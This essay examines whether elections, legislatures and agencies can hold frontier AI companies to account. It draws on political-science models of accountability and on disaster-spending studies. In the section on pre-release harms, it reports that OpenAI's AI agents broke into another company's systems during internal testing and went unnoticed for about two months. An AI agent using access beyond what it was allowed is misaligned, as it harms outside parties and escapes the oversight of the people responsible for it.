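# Whether elections and legislatures can hold AI development to account

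## What holding AI developers to account would require

In a representative democracy, citizens elect legislators, who make laws that bind everyone, including companies, and citizens can keep or replace those legislators at the next election. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. No electorate chose these companies or their leaders, so any influence the public has over their work must come mostly through elections and legislatures. It is not obvious that this can work, because voters rarely choose a candidate based on AI, legislators cannot see what happens inside the companies, and the models change several times between elections.

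A legislature might set conditions before a company builds or uses a powerful AI system, or it might only be able to punish the company afterwards and reverse what can still be reversed. People call both "holding companies to account", but the second is much less useful if the first serious harm is lasting.

### Explanation, judgement and consequence

Politicians use the word "accountability" for almost any conduct they approve of. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever can demand an answer, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

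The definition requires more than an explanation. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had written, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Bovens would call the report transparency, which a forum needs to do its work but which does not by itself make the company answerable to anyone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that in most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

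Bovens is less demanding about consequences. The forum must be able to impose a sanction but need not do so, and the sanction can be informal. Bad publicity counts, as does the forum's power to block or amend a decision. By that standard, a chief executive who is embarrassed at a televised committee hearing has faced a consequence, even if the hearing doesn't change the company's next training run.

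Bovens also holds that accountability is "in nature retrospective", since an actor gives its account after acting. Control is broader and includes orders, laws and financial incentives set in advance. Here, *before-the-fact control* means the power to set conditions on a development, delay it or forbid it before it happens. For example, a law could forbid a company to train a model above a certain size until an inspector has approved its safety plan. An *after-the-fact veto* is the power only to punish, restrict or reverse once the decision or its harm is visible, as when a law lets the state sue the company after the model has hurt someone.

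In practice, holding people to account afterwards can also control what they do beforehand, because people who expect a bad verdict often change course to avoid it. Bovens makes this point about ministers and parliaments, and it should also hold for companies that expect a fine, but only if they believe that someone will find out and the penalty is large next to what they stand to gain. The harm also has to be one that a penalty can remedy. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a decision cannot be reversed, control is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand. Putting a model online for anyone to download is one such decision, because the company cannot recall the copies.

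### From the voter to the company

Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed this chain using agency theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party (the principal) has to act through another (the agent). Voters delegate to legislators, and legislators delegate to ministers or government agencies, whose officials apply the law to companies. Officials then explain their actions to legislators, and legislators explain theirs to voters at election time.

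The link between officials and AI companies differs from the others because no government gave these companies the task of building AI. They took it up themselves, mostly with private money, so a company owes the public an account only where some law requires one. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a nested set of principals and agents, in which society relies on governments and governments rely on laboratories. This describes the dependence well enough, but it overstates how far laboratories already answer to governments, an obligation that legislators have to create.

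A voter who wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before they train a larger model has one vote to cast on taxes, health care, immigration and AI together, and may never learn how the winning candidate voted on an AI bill. Agency theory separates two problems here. In *adverse selection*, the voter picks the wrong person because the candidates' real views and abilities are hard to tell apart. In *moral hazard*, the voter picks a suitable person who then slackens because nobody is watching. Strøm judged parliamentary government well suited to dealing with adverse selection but a less certain cure for moral hazard. Legislators can also hand a hard choice to an expert agency and deny responsibility for the result. *Delegation and accountability*, by Fox and Jordan, examines this "plausible deniability".

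If an AI bill becomes law, the agency carrying it out needs staff, money and a head who cares about the task. In the United States, that head usually works for a president elected separately from Congress. Legislators also have to check how the agency uses its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by the research staff of the US Congress, describes two ways to do this, using terms from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens, interest groups and journalists raise complaints, then respond to them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) records that Congress has tended to prefer fire alarms. Patrols take time and win few votes, while scandals attract press coverage.

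Fire alarms can work well. The manual's example is the long waits for treatment at US veterans' hospitals. Reporters and an inspector general exposed the waits in 2014, which led to investigations by both parties and a new law. But veterans and their families knew they were waiting. When a company uses an AI system only internally, its employees are best placed to raise the alarm, and they may risk their jobs by doing so.

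An official who questions an AI company needs to know which systems it has, what they can do and who approved their use. Identifying who is responsible can be difficult because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders struggle to say who should answer for it. The official can instead hold the whole company responsible. That settles who pays a fine, but the official still learns little about who could have stopped the project.

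### Training, internal use and release

A frontier AI company makes at least three kinds of decisions that the public might want to control. It decides whether to train a model, how large to make it, and what methods to use. It decides how its own staff and software will use the finished model. And it decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

Most of the attention goes to the release of models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking-related abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A month earlier Anthropic had disclosed "Model 2", which was apparently more powerful than its best public model. Staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release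 it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training". The sources gave the public a kind of warning, but readers cannot question anonymous employees, and neither company had to answer to a legislature for what they described.

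*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons to worry about models that the public never uses. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions that comply with any request. They may also let those models change experimental code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. Internal use also affects later releases, because a company that uses its best model for AI research is already deciding what it will be able to sell and how soon. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

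AI systems can also cause harm before they are released. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. If people with full access needed about two months, a legislature that relies on news reports will probably need longer.

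*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A law that applies only once a model is released would then miss the period when the most capable model is already in use. Kwon and Casper add that outsiders can learn about a public product from sources such as user complaints, independent research and press coverage, but can learn about internal use only if the company chooses to disclose it.

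### What a legislature can use

The instruments below are those of the US Congress, though most legislatures have some version of them.

| Instrument | What legislators can do with it | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Require tests, licences or reports; forbid an activity; set penalties | Before or after the fact, depending on how they write it |
| Budget | Fund or starve an agency; attach conditions to public money | Mostly before |
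| Confirmation of officials | Question nominees, obtain commitments from them, reject them | Before the official takes office |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Demand testimony and documents from officials and companies | Mostly after; before, when a committee is preparing a bill |
| Oversight of agencies | Review how officials apply the law; overturn their rules; impeach them | Mostly after |

Only a statute can order a private company to do something or to refrain from it. Control over funding gives Congress strong power over an agency, because it can specify what the agency may spend money on, how much and until when. It gives Congress little power over a company funded by investors and customers, except when the government is a buyer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that when legislatures approve money for military AI, they should attach questions about who can stop a system.

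Congressional committees can subpoena companies, legally requiring them to provide testimony or documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) sets out the limits on this power. The inquiry must fall within the committee's field and serve a valid legislative purpose, and witnesses keep their constitutional rights. In the House of Representatives, most committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while most Senate committees require the chair to get the consent of the senior member from the other party. Other members acting alone can only ask for voluntary cooperation. If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the company must comply. A committee also has to know roughly what to ask for, which is difficult if the company has not disclosed that a model exists.

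Some forms of congressional oversight apply to the government rather than to AI companies. Congress can impeach federal officials and judges, but not executives of private firms. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency regulations, which could include rules on AI, but no equally fast way to create them.

### Four difficulties

Many voters reward or punish the politicians in office for how things have gone, a habit political scientists call retrospective voting. Because these voters judge what has already happened, a legislator who helps prevent a disaster has difficulty getting credit for it.

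AI may also have low *salience*, meaning that it counts for little when people decide how to vote, whatever they think about it. Someone can want strict rules for AI companies and still vote entirely on the price of food. A legislator can ignore that person's opinion on AI without losing their vote.

Legislators see little of AI development themselves, so they depend on what companies publish, what agencies find out and what employees leak. Few of them could judge a technical safety report without help.

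Law is also slow. The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. The Next Web quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in June 2026 that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" while policy was "moving very slowly". For example, news of Astra's delay was out by 10 August 2026, and on 1 September OpenAI announced its coming release. A legislature can hardly hold a hearing in three weeks, let alone pass a bill.

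The best reason to still expect success is that legislatures can bind all the competitors within a country at once, which no company can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A statute could slow them all, so that a careful company does not lose its place to a careless one. It cannot bind foreign rivals, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Legislators also do not have to wait until voters are angry, if they expect voters to blame them later.

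Political action usually follows an event that outsiders can see. Voters punish visible failures, legislators who rely on outside complaints need someone to witness the problem, and committees generally hold hearings after a story breaks. Companies' decisions about training and internal use of AI produce few such events, and the first large one could be an irreversible harm. Legislators could require companies to report these decisions in advance, but they would have to pass that law without the kind of event that usually prompts them to act.

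## Formal models of elections as a check on politicians

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have used simple mathematical models to work out when elections control politicians. In a typical model, a politician in office chooses a policy. Voters observe something about the choice or its results, then decide whether to keep that politician or elect a challenger. Real voters don't make these calculations, but the models show what voters would have to see, and by when, for the fear of losing office to change a politician's decision. The modellers mostly had taxes and public spending in mind, so applying their results to AI takes some inference.

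### Re-election as a reward for performance

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, modeled a politician who gains personally from public spending, for instance through campaign contributions from contractors, and so wants more of it than voters do. Voters set a limit on spending and re-elect the incumbent only if spending stays within it. The politician can take as much as possible now and lose office, or take less and keep the job. Voters do best with the strictest limit that still leaves the politician better off keeping the job.

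That limit has to leave the politician something, because one who gains nothing by obeying it will take as much as possible and leave office. Barro calculated that if the job pays the same as work outside politics, an obedient politician keeps a share 1 − e^(−rT) of the most they could have taken, where T is the length of the term in years and r is the rate at which they discount future income. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the share is about 10% for a two-year term, 18% for a four-year term and 26% for a six-year term. Shorter terms give voters more control because the next election is never far off. But elections cost money and take time, and Barro's rough figures for American state and local government suggested a best term of two to three years.

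In Barro's model, voters can see exactly what the politician does. Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) drops this assumption. The incumbent first learns how favourable circumstances are and then chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by circumstances, and re-elect the incumbent if it reaches a standard they have set. The incumbent does just enough to reach the standard, or does nothing if circumstances are so poor that reaching it would take more effort than another term is worth. Voters therefore need a standard high enough to make incumbents work but not so high that they give up. In Ferejohn's simplest case, incumbents give up half the time even under the best standard voters can set.

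Ferejohn thought voters should hold the standard for re-election constant. *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on his article by Gieczewski and Li (2023), found that incumbents make more effort early on if voters relax the standard over time, presumably because an easier standard later makes the office more valuable now. This corrects an error in Ferejohn's article but doesn't change the basic mechanism.

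For this to work, voters don't have to understand a policy or even have heard of it, as long as they can tell how well they themselves are doing. Ferejohn cites the political scientist V. O. Key, who argued that incumbents facing voters who judge them this way will use their initiative when something unexpected happens between elections. This would be an advantage with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

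But an incumbent's work helps them win re-election only if voters can see its results before the vote. Suppose an incumbent works hard to get safety tests for a kind of system that would otherwise cause serious harm in eight years' time. At the next election, voters see no benefit from the tests and may notice a cost, such as a cancelled investment. Under Ferejohn's voting rule, the work doesn't help the incumbent meet the voters' standard for re-election, so an incumbent who cares only about re-election doesn't do it.

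### Choosing a better politician

In Ferejohn's model, politicians are all alike. Voters who remove one get an identical replacement, so they lose nothing by carrying out their threat. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) considered what happens when politicians differ. He distinguished *sanctioning* poor performance from *selecting* good types of politician, and argued that voters mainly select.

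A forward-looking voter wants whoever will govern better from now on. If an incumbent has done badly but still seems better than the challenger, voting them out as punishment means accepting a worse government. Most voters won't do that, and the incumbent knows it. Past performance still matters, but mainly as evidence of what kind of person the incumbent is. Removing a poor performer can also serve both purposes. If good politicians are simply those who work hard when nobody is watching, it both sanctions the incumbent and selects for better politicians.

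When nobody can see a danger yet, selecting good politicians is more promising than sanctioning bad ones. A conscientious legislator may insist on safety tests even if no voter ever notices, and regardless of whether the harm would come before or after the election. But such legislators are hard to find, because voters judge candidates by what they can observe, which is mostly their record on other matters. A good record on schools is some evidence of honesty and diligence, but little evidence of whether a candidate would recognise a dangerous AI system.

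### Doing the popular thing

Voters can also draw the wrong conclusion from a good decision. In Maskin and Tirole's 2004 article *The Politician and the Judge*, an official chooses between two options, one of which voters think is probably right. The official knows which one is right. Some officials want what fully informed voters would want and the rest want the opposite, but voters can't tell the two kinds of official apart.

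Suppose, for example, that voters think there is a 60% chance that AI companies can safely go ahead without inspections, and that 60% of politicians are good, meaning that they share voters' interests. Suppose also that every official does what he or she prefers. An official who orders inspections is then either a good one in a world that needs them (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%) or a bad one in a world that doesn't (0.4 × 0.6 = 24%), so voters should put the chance that the official is good at 50%. A new official has a 60% chance of being good, so sensible voters will replace the one who ordered inspections, even if the inspections were needed. They will keep an official who leaves the companies alone, because the same reasoning gives that official a 69% chance of being good.

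An official who cares more about staying in office than about making the right decision will foresee this and choose the popular option whatever the facts, which is known as *pandering*. When every official panders, voters get the policy they would have picked without the official's knowledge, and they learn nothing about whom they have elected. Maskin and Tirole conclude that voters would then do better to decide directly or to give the decision to someone who never faces election.

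The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a similar theory in 2001. Voters in their model want to know whether an executive is competent, while voters in Maskin and Tirole's want to know whose side the official is on. An article on this line of research from Stanford GSB (2011) explains that if voters probably won't learn how a decision turned out, an unpopular choice carries a heavier burden of proof, so an executive who is in doubt should do the popular thing.

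Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that US presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average are the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise. One explanation is that a single decision is unlikely to determine whether such a president is re-elected.

Pandering no longer helps officials win reelection if voters learn before the election that the decision was wrong. In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official who values another term three times as much as getting their way on a decision will do the right thing, even against personal preference, if voters have more than a one-in-three chance of learning in time whether the decision was right. If the chance is below one in three, every official might pick the popular option.

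Maskin and Tirole assume that voters are equally likely to learn whether a decision was right whichever option the official chooses, which is doubtful for precautions. If an official refuses inspections and a disaster follows, voters learn that the refusal was wrong. If the official orders inspections and nothing happens, voters can't tell whether the inspections prevented a disaster or whether none was coming.

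Maskin and Tirole also consider officials who have to spend time or money to learn the facts. A politician who plans to follow public opinion has little reason to learn them and good reason to pay for polls. Maskin and Tirole suggest leaving technical decisions to judges or appointed officials. But they also want elected politicians to make the most important decisions, partly because someone who hopes to be remembered for a great decision is less tempted to pander on it. Rules for frontier AI are both technical and important, so the two recommendations conflict. Legislators could decide how much risk is acceptable and let an agency decide how to measure it, but they would then have to supervise the agency.

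Morelli and Van Weelden (2012), in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, studied which issues lead politicians to pander, using a version of the same model in which election results depend partly on luck. Models of this kind predict less pandering when politicians know much more than voters and the right choice depends on that knowledge, as in technical or secret matters. This should help with AI only if politicians do know more, and a legislator may know little more than voters about an unreleased AI model.

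Legislators also decide as a group. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, models politicians who each have private evidence about the best policy and answer to different constituencies. Under certain conditions, they misrepresent their evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt a popular policy. A member who has heard a credible warning about an AI system might therefore play it down in committee, even though the other members would have acted on it.

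### One vote for many issues

These models mostly take one decision at a time, but a voter has a single vote on everything an incumbent has done. Suppose that 60% of voters want companies to test frontier AI before using it and 40% don't. If 5% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue and 10% of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry, a candidate who backs testing gains 3% of the electorate and loses 4%. A candidate who wants to win therefore opposes it. The majority can lose in this way whenever the minority cares more about the issue.

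In Ferejohn's model, if each voter looks only at their own benefits, an incumbent can win by satisfying whichever majority asks for the least and ignoring everyone else. Voters then compete to be in that majority by lowering their demands, until they have no control over the incumbent. They regain control if they all judge by the same overall measure, such as the state of the economy. AI safety has no equivalent of the unemployment rate, so it is hard to see what common measure voters would use.

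The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate studied a remedy they call *issue unbundling*. In a ballot measure, citizens vote on one question separately, so they don't have to weigh it against a candidate's other positions. In the example above, testing wins by 60 to 40. How strongly people feel then affects the result only by changing who votes.

Electing an official with a single job has a similar effect. Besley and Coate found that consumers pay less for electricity in US states that elect their utility regulators. Where a governor appoints the regulator, a voter angry about electricity bills has to weigh them against everything else the governor does. Elected regulators may also be pandering, since customers notice a low bill more readily than a well-maintained grid. Maskin and Tirole cite the result alongside evidence that elected judges pander more than appointed ones.

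A ballot measure also relies on what voters already know. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a direct vote beats an unelected official only if voters are more likely to be right about the question than the official is to share their interests. Direct votes therefore work better on familiar questions. Residents voting on a nearby data centre, as some Americans did in 2026, can form a view on noise and electricity bills much more easily than on which tests a company should run before training a model. A direct vote gives the majority what it wants even when a minority suffers far more than the majority gains, so Maskin and Tirole prefer officials to referendums when such losses are likely. Voters decide a measure on a single day, but an agency still has to enforce the result afterwards.

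### A worked example on term length

In an example with illustrative figures, an incumbent can completely prevent a serious AI accident by taking a precaution, such as requiring inspections that the companies dislike. An incumbent who takes the precaution loses 3 percentage points of the vote at the next election. Without it, the accident has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, and the incumbent loses 20 points if it happens before the election.

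An incumbent who cares only about votes takes the precaution if the chance of an accident before the election, multiplied by 20, is more than 3, which means a chance above 15%. The chance of an accident within T years is 1 − 0.95^T.

| Length of term | Chance of an accident within the term | Expected loss if blame costs 20 points | Expected loss if blame costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.8% | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
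| 4 years | 18.5% | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 6 years | 26.5% | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |

A member of the US House of Representatives serves a two-year term, a president four years and a senator six. With the full penalty, the two-year incumbent does not take the precaution, while the four-year and six-year incumbents do. The four-year incumbent's decision is close. If that incumbent first learns of the danger a year into the term, the chance of an accident in the remaining three years is 14.3%, which is too low for the incumbent to take the precaution.

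The full penalty is probably an overestimate, because voters may blame the company or a previous government, and a bad enough accident may prevent a normal election. If there is only an even chance that the penalty falls on the incumbent, its expected size drops to 10 points and the break-even chance rises to 30%. Both the four-year and the six-year incumbent then neglect the precaution, and a term would have to last about seven years to change that. An inspection regime that only halves the risk would weaken the incentive just as much.

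Longer terms therefore help with slow dangers, because more of the possible accidents fall within the incumbent's term, but they also mean voters can check politicians less often. By Barro's formula, going from two-year to six-year terms raises the share that a self-serving politician can keep from about 10% to 26%. In this example, the same change raises the chance that neglect causes an accident during the incumbent's term by the same amount. The figures match only because both calculations use a rate of 5%, but they give an idea of how much of one kind of control voters might lose to gain more of the other. Maskin and Tirole left the effect of term length on pandering out of their analysis because it was too complicated.

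An ordinary legislator has a weaker incentive than the incumbent in the example, who can impose the precaution alone. A member of Congress who votes for inspections loses the 3 points even if the bill fails, and the accident may then happen anyway. But politicians care about more than votes. The officials in Maskin and Tirole's model also want a legacy, and a politician who sees AI as the great issue of the time might accept the loss. The desire for a legacy is probably a stronger motive for building something than for preventing something.

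### Harm that nobody can undo

Elections work largely by trial and error, which is tolerable when the effects of a mistake, such as a bad budget, last only a few years. If the harm is irreversible, voters can't undo it by replacing the government, so elections can help only by deterring politicians from causing it.

The threat of losing an election deters an incumbent only up to a point, because voters can do no more than remove the incumbent from office. If an accident is bad enough to lose the incumbent the election, one a hundred times worse carries the same penalty. An incumbent who cares only about re-election therefore has no more reason to prevent the worse accident than the lesser one, if the two are equally likely.

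The threat of being voted out also has to be believable. Ferejohn argues that voters can't commit to a punishment they won't later want to carry out. After a catastrophe, they might prefer an experienced incumbent to an untested challenger. If Fearon is right that voters mainly try to choose good politicians rather than punish bad ones, they will keep whoever seems better able to cope. The worst harms are also the most likely to prevent an election from taking place, in which case there would be no electoral penalty.

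Deterrence would work better if voters could punish the neglect itself, before any harm occurred. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluators, such as the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which make voters more likely to learn how well officials have done. They tentatively suggest that these evaluators should not be elected, since elected evaluators might pander too.

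Suppose the worked example included such an evaluator, with a 20% chance each year of exposing a missing precaution, and that the incumbent would lose 10 points if this happened. Over two years, the chance of exposure would be 36% and the expected loss 3.6 points. Even the two-year incumbent would then take the precaution, whether or not an accident was likely before the election. But the evaluator would need access to the companies, and 10 points is a lot for voters to take away when no accident has happened.

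### Parties, reputations and challengers

Politicians often look further ahead than these models allow. Many belong to parties that will outlast them, and a party can punish a member who damages its reputation. Barro expected parties to have longer horizons than individual politicians. He thought parties might control politicians in their last term, who no longer face re-election, by rewarding good conduct with later appointments.

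In the worked example, a party that is sure of two four-year terms faces a 33.7% chance of an accident while it governs, which is above the 30% break-even, so it takes the precaution even with the halved penalty. But few parties are sure of a second term. If a party has an even chance of winning one, and voters blame whoever is in office when the accident happens, the chance of an accident while it governs falls to 26.1% and it neglects the precaution too. The longer horizon helps much more if voters remember which party made the decision.

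Permanence makes a party care about the distant future, but it also makes the party less afraid of losing the next election. In a two-party system, the losing party can expect to return when the other one fails. Ferejohn found that voters therefore have less control over such parties than over incumbents who are unlikely to come back.

Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, show that officeholders who try to influence what voters believe about them may behave better or worse as a result. For example, a senator might act early on AI to be known for foresight, or leave it alone, possibly for a whole career, to be known as a friend of new industry.

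Challengers could draw attention to a danger that the incumbent has ignored. In Ferejohn's model, voters ignore challengers' promises because nothing binds challengers after they win. Maskin and Tirole also consider promises that candidates have to keep. If candidates will promise anything to get elected, such promises increase pandering. If candidates promise only what they prefer, and most of them share the voters' interests, then the option that most candidates promise is probably the right one. In that case, if candidates who disagree about nearly everything else promised the same AI safeguard, voters could take that as some evidence that the safeguard is right.

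Stanford GSB described the effect of a challenger's criticism as an open question: fear of it could make incumbents decide better or worse. A challenger can attack an incumbent for neglecting a precaution, or for driving away jobs by taking it. The second attack is probably easier to make before any accident has happened, because voters can already see the job losses.

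## Studies of how voters judge past performance

The theory of retrospective voting comes largely from books by V. O. Key in 1966 and Morris Fiorina in 1981. Many researchers have since found that incumbents lose votes when incomes fall. But the economy is a poor guide to how voters treat precautions, because it is hard to tell how much of a recession a government caused or could have prevented. Natural disasters make a better test, because presidents do not cause hurricanes and public accounts record what the government spent before and after them.

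### Spending before and after disasters

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used US disaster spending to test whether voters reward prevention. They covered nearly every county in the country and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control or earthquake planning. They also had estimates of the damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes.

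They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, allowing for the damage and the party's previous result in the county. Their model gave each county and each election year its own baseline, so counties that always vote Republican and years when the president's party does badly everywhere don't distort the result. This let them test whether the party did unusually well in a county that had received unusually large sums.

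Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero, and the difference from zero was small enough to be chance.

Noisy data are unlikely to explain why the study found no effect. Healy and Malhotra calculated that if voters valued preparedness as much as relief, an extra dollar of preparedness spending per person would have won about 0.22 points at the spending levels of 2000. The upper end of the margin of error on their estimate is a gain of only about 0.03 points.

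The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with government spending on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million nationally, reduced damage by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, in a single cycle, saving $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last for years, so the total saving was about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation. This is an average, and governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would have saved less. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a newer figure of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce.

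Federal spending nevertheless moved towards relief. The table shows spending per person, in 2008 dollars, over the three years before each election. It leaves out grants to fire departments, which after 2001 were mostly for dealing with terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
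| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

A government seeking votes would spend this way, though that doesn't prove votes were the reason. Officials at the federal disaster agency, FEMA, told Healy and Malhotra that after a major earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims.

The estimate of how many votes relief wins may be too high, because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for previous results, but if officials also favoured counties that were already moving towards the party, relief would look more effective than it was. Preparedness spending was not linked to political support in this way, so the finding that it won no votes is probably more reliable.

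Damage itself had no clear effect on the vote. A president who cared only about re-election would therefore lose little from a flood and would gain from the relief cheques that followed. Legislators may have no better reason to prepare. In a preliminary check on Senate elections, Healy and Malhotra again found that preparedness had an effect close to zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

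### Why preparedness won no votes

Disaster prevention projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than the others. This is evidence against the explanation that voters don't reward prevention because a project such as a flood barrier takes years to build and a later president gets the credit. Voters also didn't respond to the largest projects, which should have been the easiest to notice. Money spent in the year before an election had about the same effect as money spent over three years, so voters weren't forgetting the early part of a term. The "myopia" in Healy and Malhotra's title refers to voters rewarding spending only once a disaster had happened.

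Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that reached them personally. Like most preparedness spending, safety rules for frontier AI would protect the public as a whole without paying individuals.

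News coverage, which Healy and Malhotra did not measure, may explain much of the rest. Reporters cover floods, but few cover engineers strengthening a levee. Airport security is also preventive, but every passenger sees it, and it received large sums after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A disaster elsewhere can also make people notice a danger at home. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit. Interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, although the two polls did not ask quite the same question.

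### What voters want and what they reward

Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Election results alone can't establish this, because someone who values flood defences but doesn't know who paid for them votes just like someone who doesn't care. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, instead surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said spending on prevention should come first, and 20% said relief should. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

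They also asked each respondent to rate four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had or had not increased spending on prevention or on relief. They told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. More spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as more spending on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

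People may give pollsters the answer that sounds responsible. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents for their thoughts on disaster spending before mentioning prevention, and 30% brought it up, nearly as many as the 33% who brought up relief. The researchers also looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures that reached the ballot the same way over a similar period. The difference is only about one measure, but the result suggests that voters will pay for prevention when asked about it separately.

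The surveys and the election results can both be right, because Gilens and colleagues told their respondents exactly what the governor had done, while most real voters never find out. WashU's *Preparation versus relief understanding public support for natural disaster spending* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that also points to a lack of information. They found that people who oppose preparedness spending tend to know little about its advantages or misunderstand them, and that having lived through a disaster makes little difference.

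Politicians may be misinformed too. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to tell voters about their preventive work, and voters cannot reward work they don't know about.

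A later study of actual elections found much the same as Healy and Malhotra. In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2023) studied French municipalities where the incumbent sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Natural disasters reduced mayors' chances of winning. Prevention plans significantly reduced what disasters cost the municipality, but mayors gained no votes from them, although voters did reward other investment and lower debt. People presumably know more about their mayor's work than about a president's, so this is fairly strong evidence that voters don't notice prevention just because it works.

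Publicity might help politicians get credit for prevention. In the late 1990s FEMA ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the vote in the chosen counties shifted 1.9 points more towards the Democrats, who then held the presidency, than it did elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. Still, a legislator who wanted credit for AI safeguards would probably have to campaign on them, because few voters will notice the safeguards working.

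### Recent events and bad luck

Larry Bartels, a political scientist, found that income growth outside election years has very little effect on US election results. In surveys and experiments, voters said they meant to judge a president on all four years, but they mostly considered the last six months. This is hard to reconcile with the disaster data, in which relief counted about equally whenever it arrived. Perhaps people remember a cheque after a flood better than a good year for wages. If voters judged AI policy as they judge the economy, a decision early in a president's term would have little effect on the next election, even if it shaped several generations of models.

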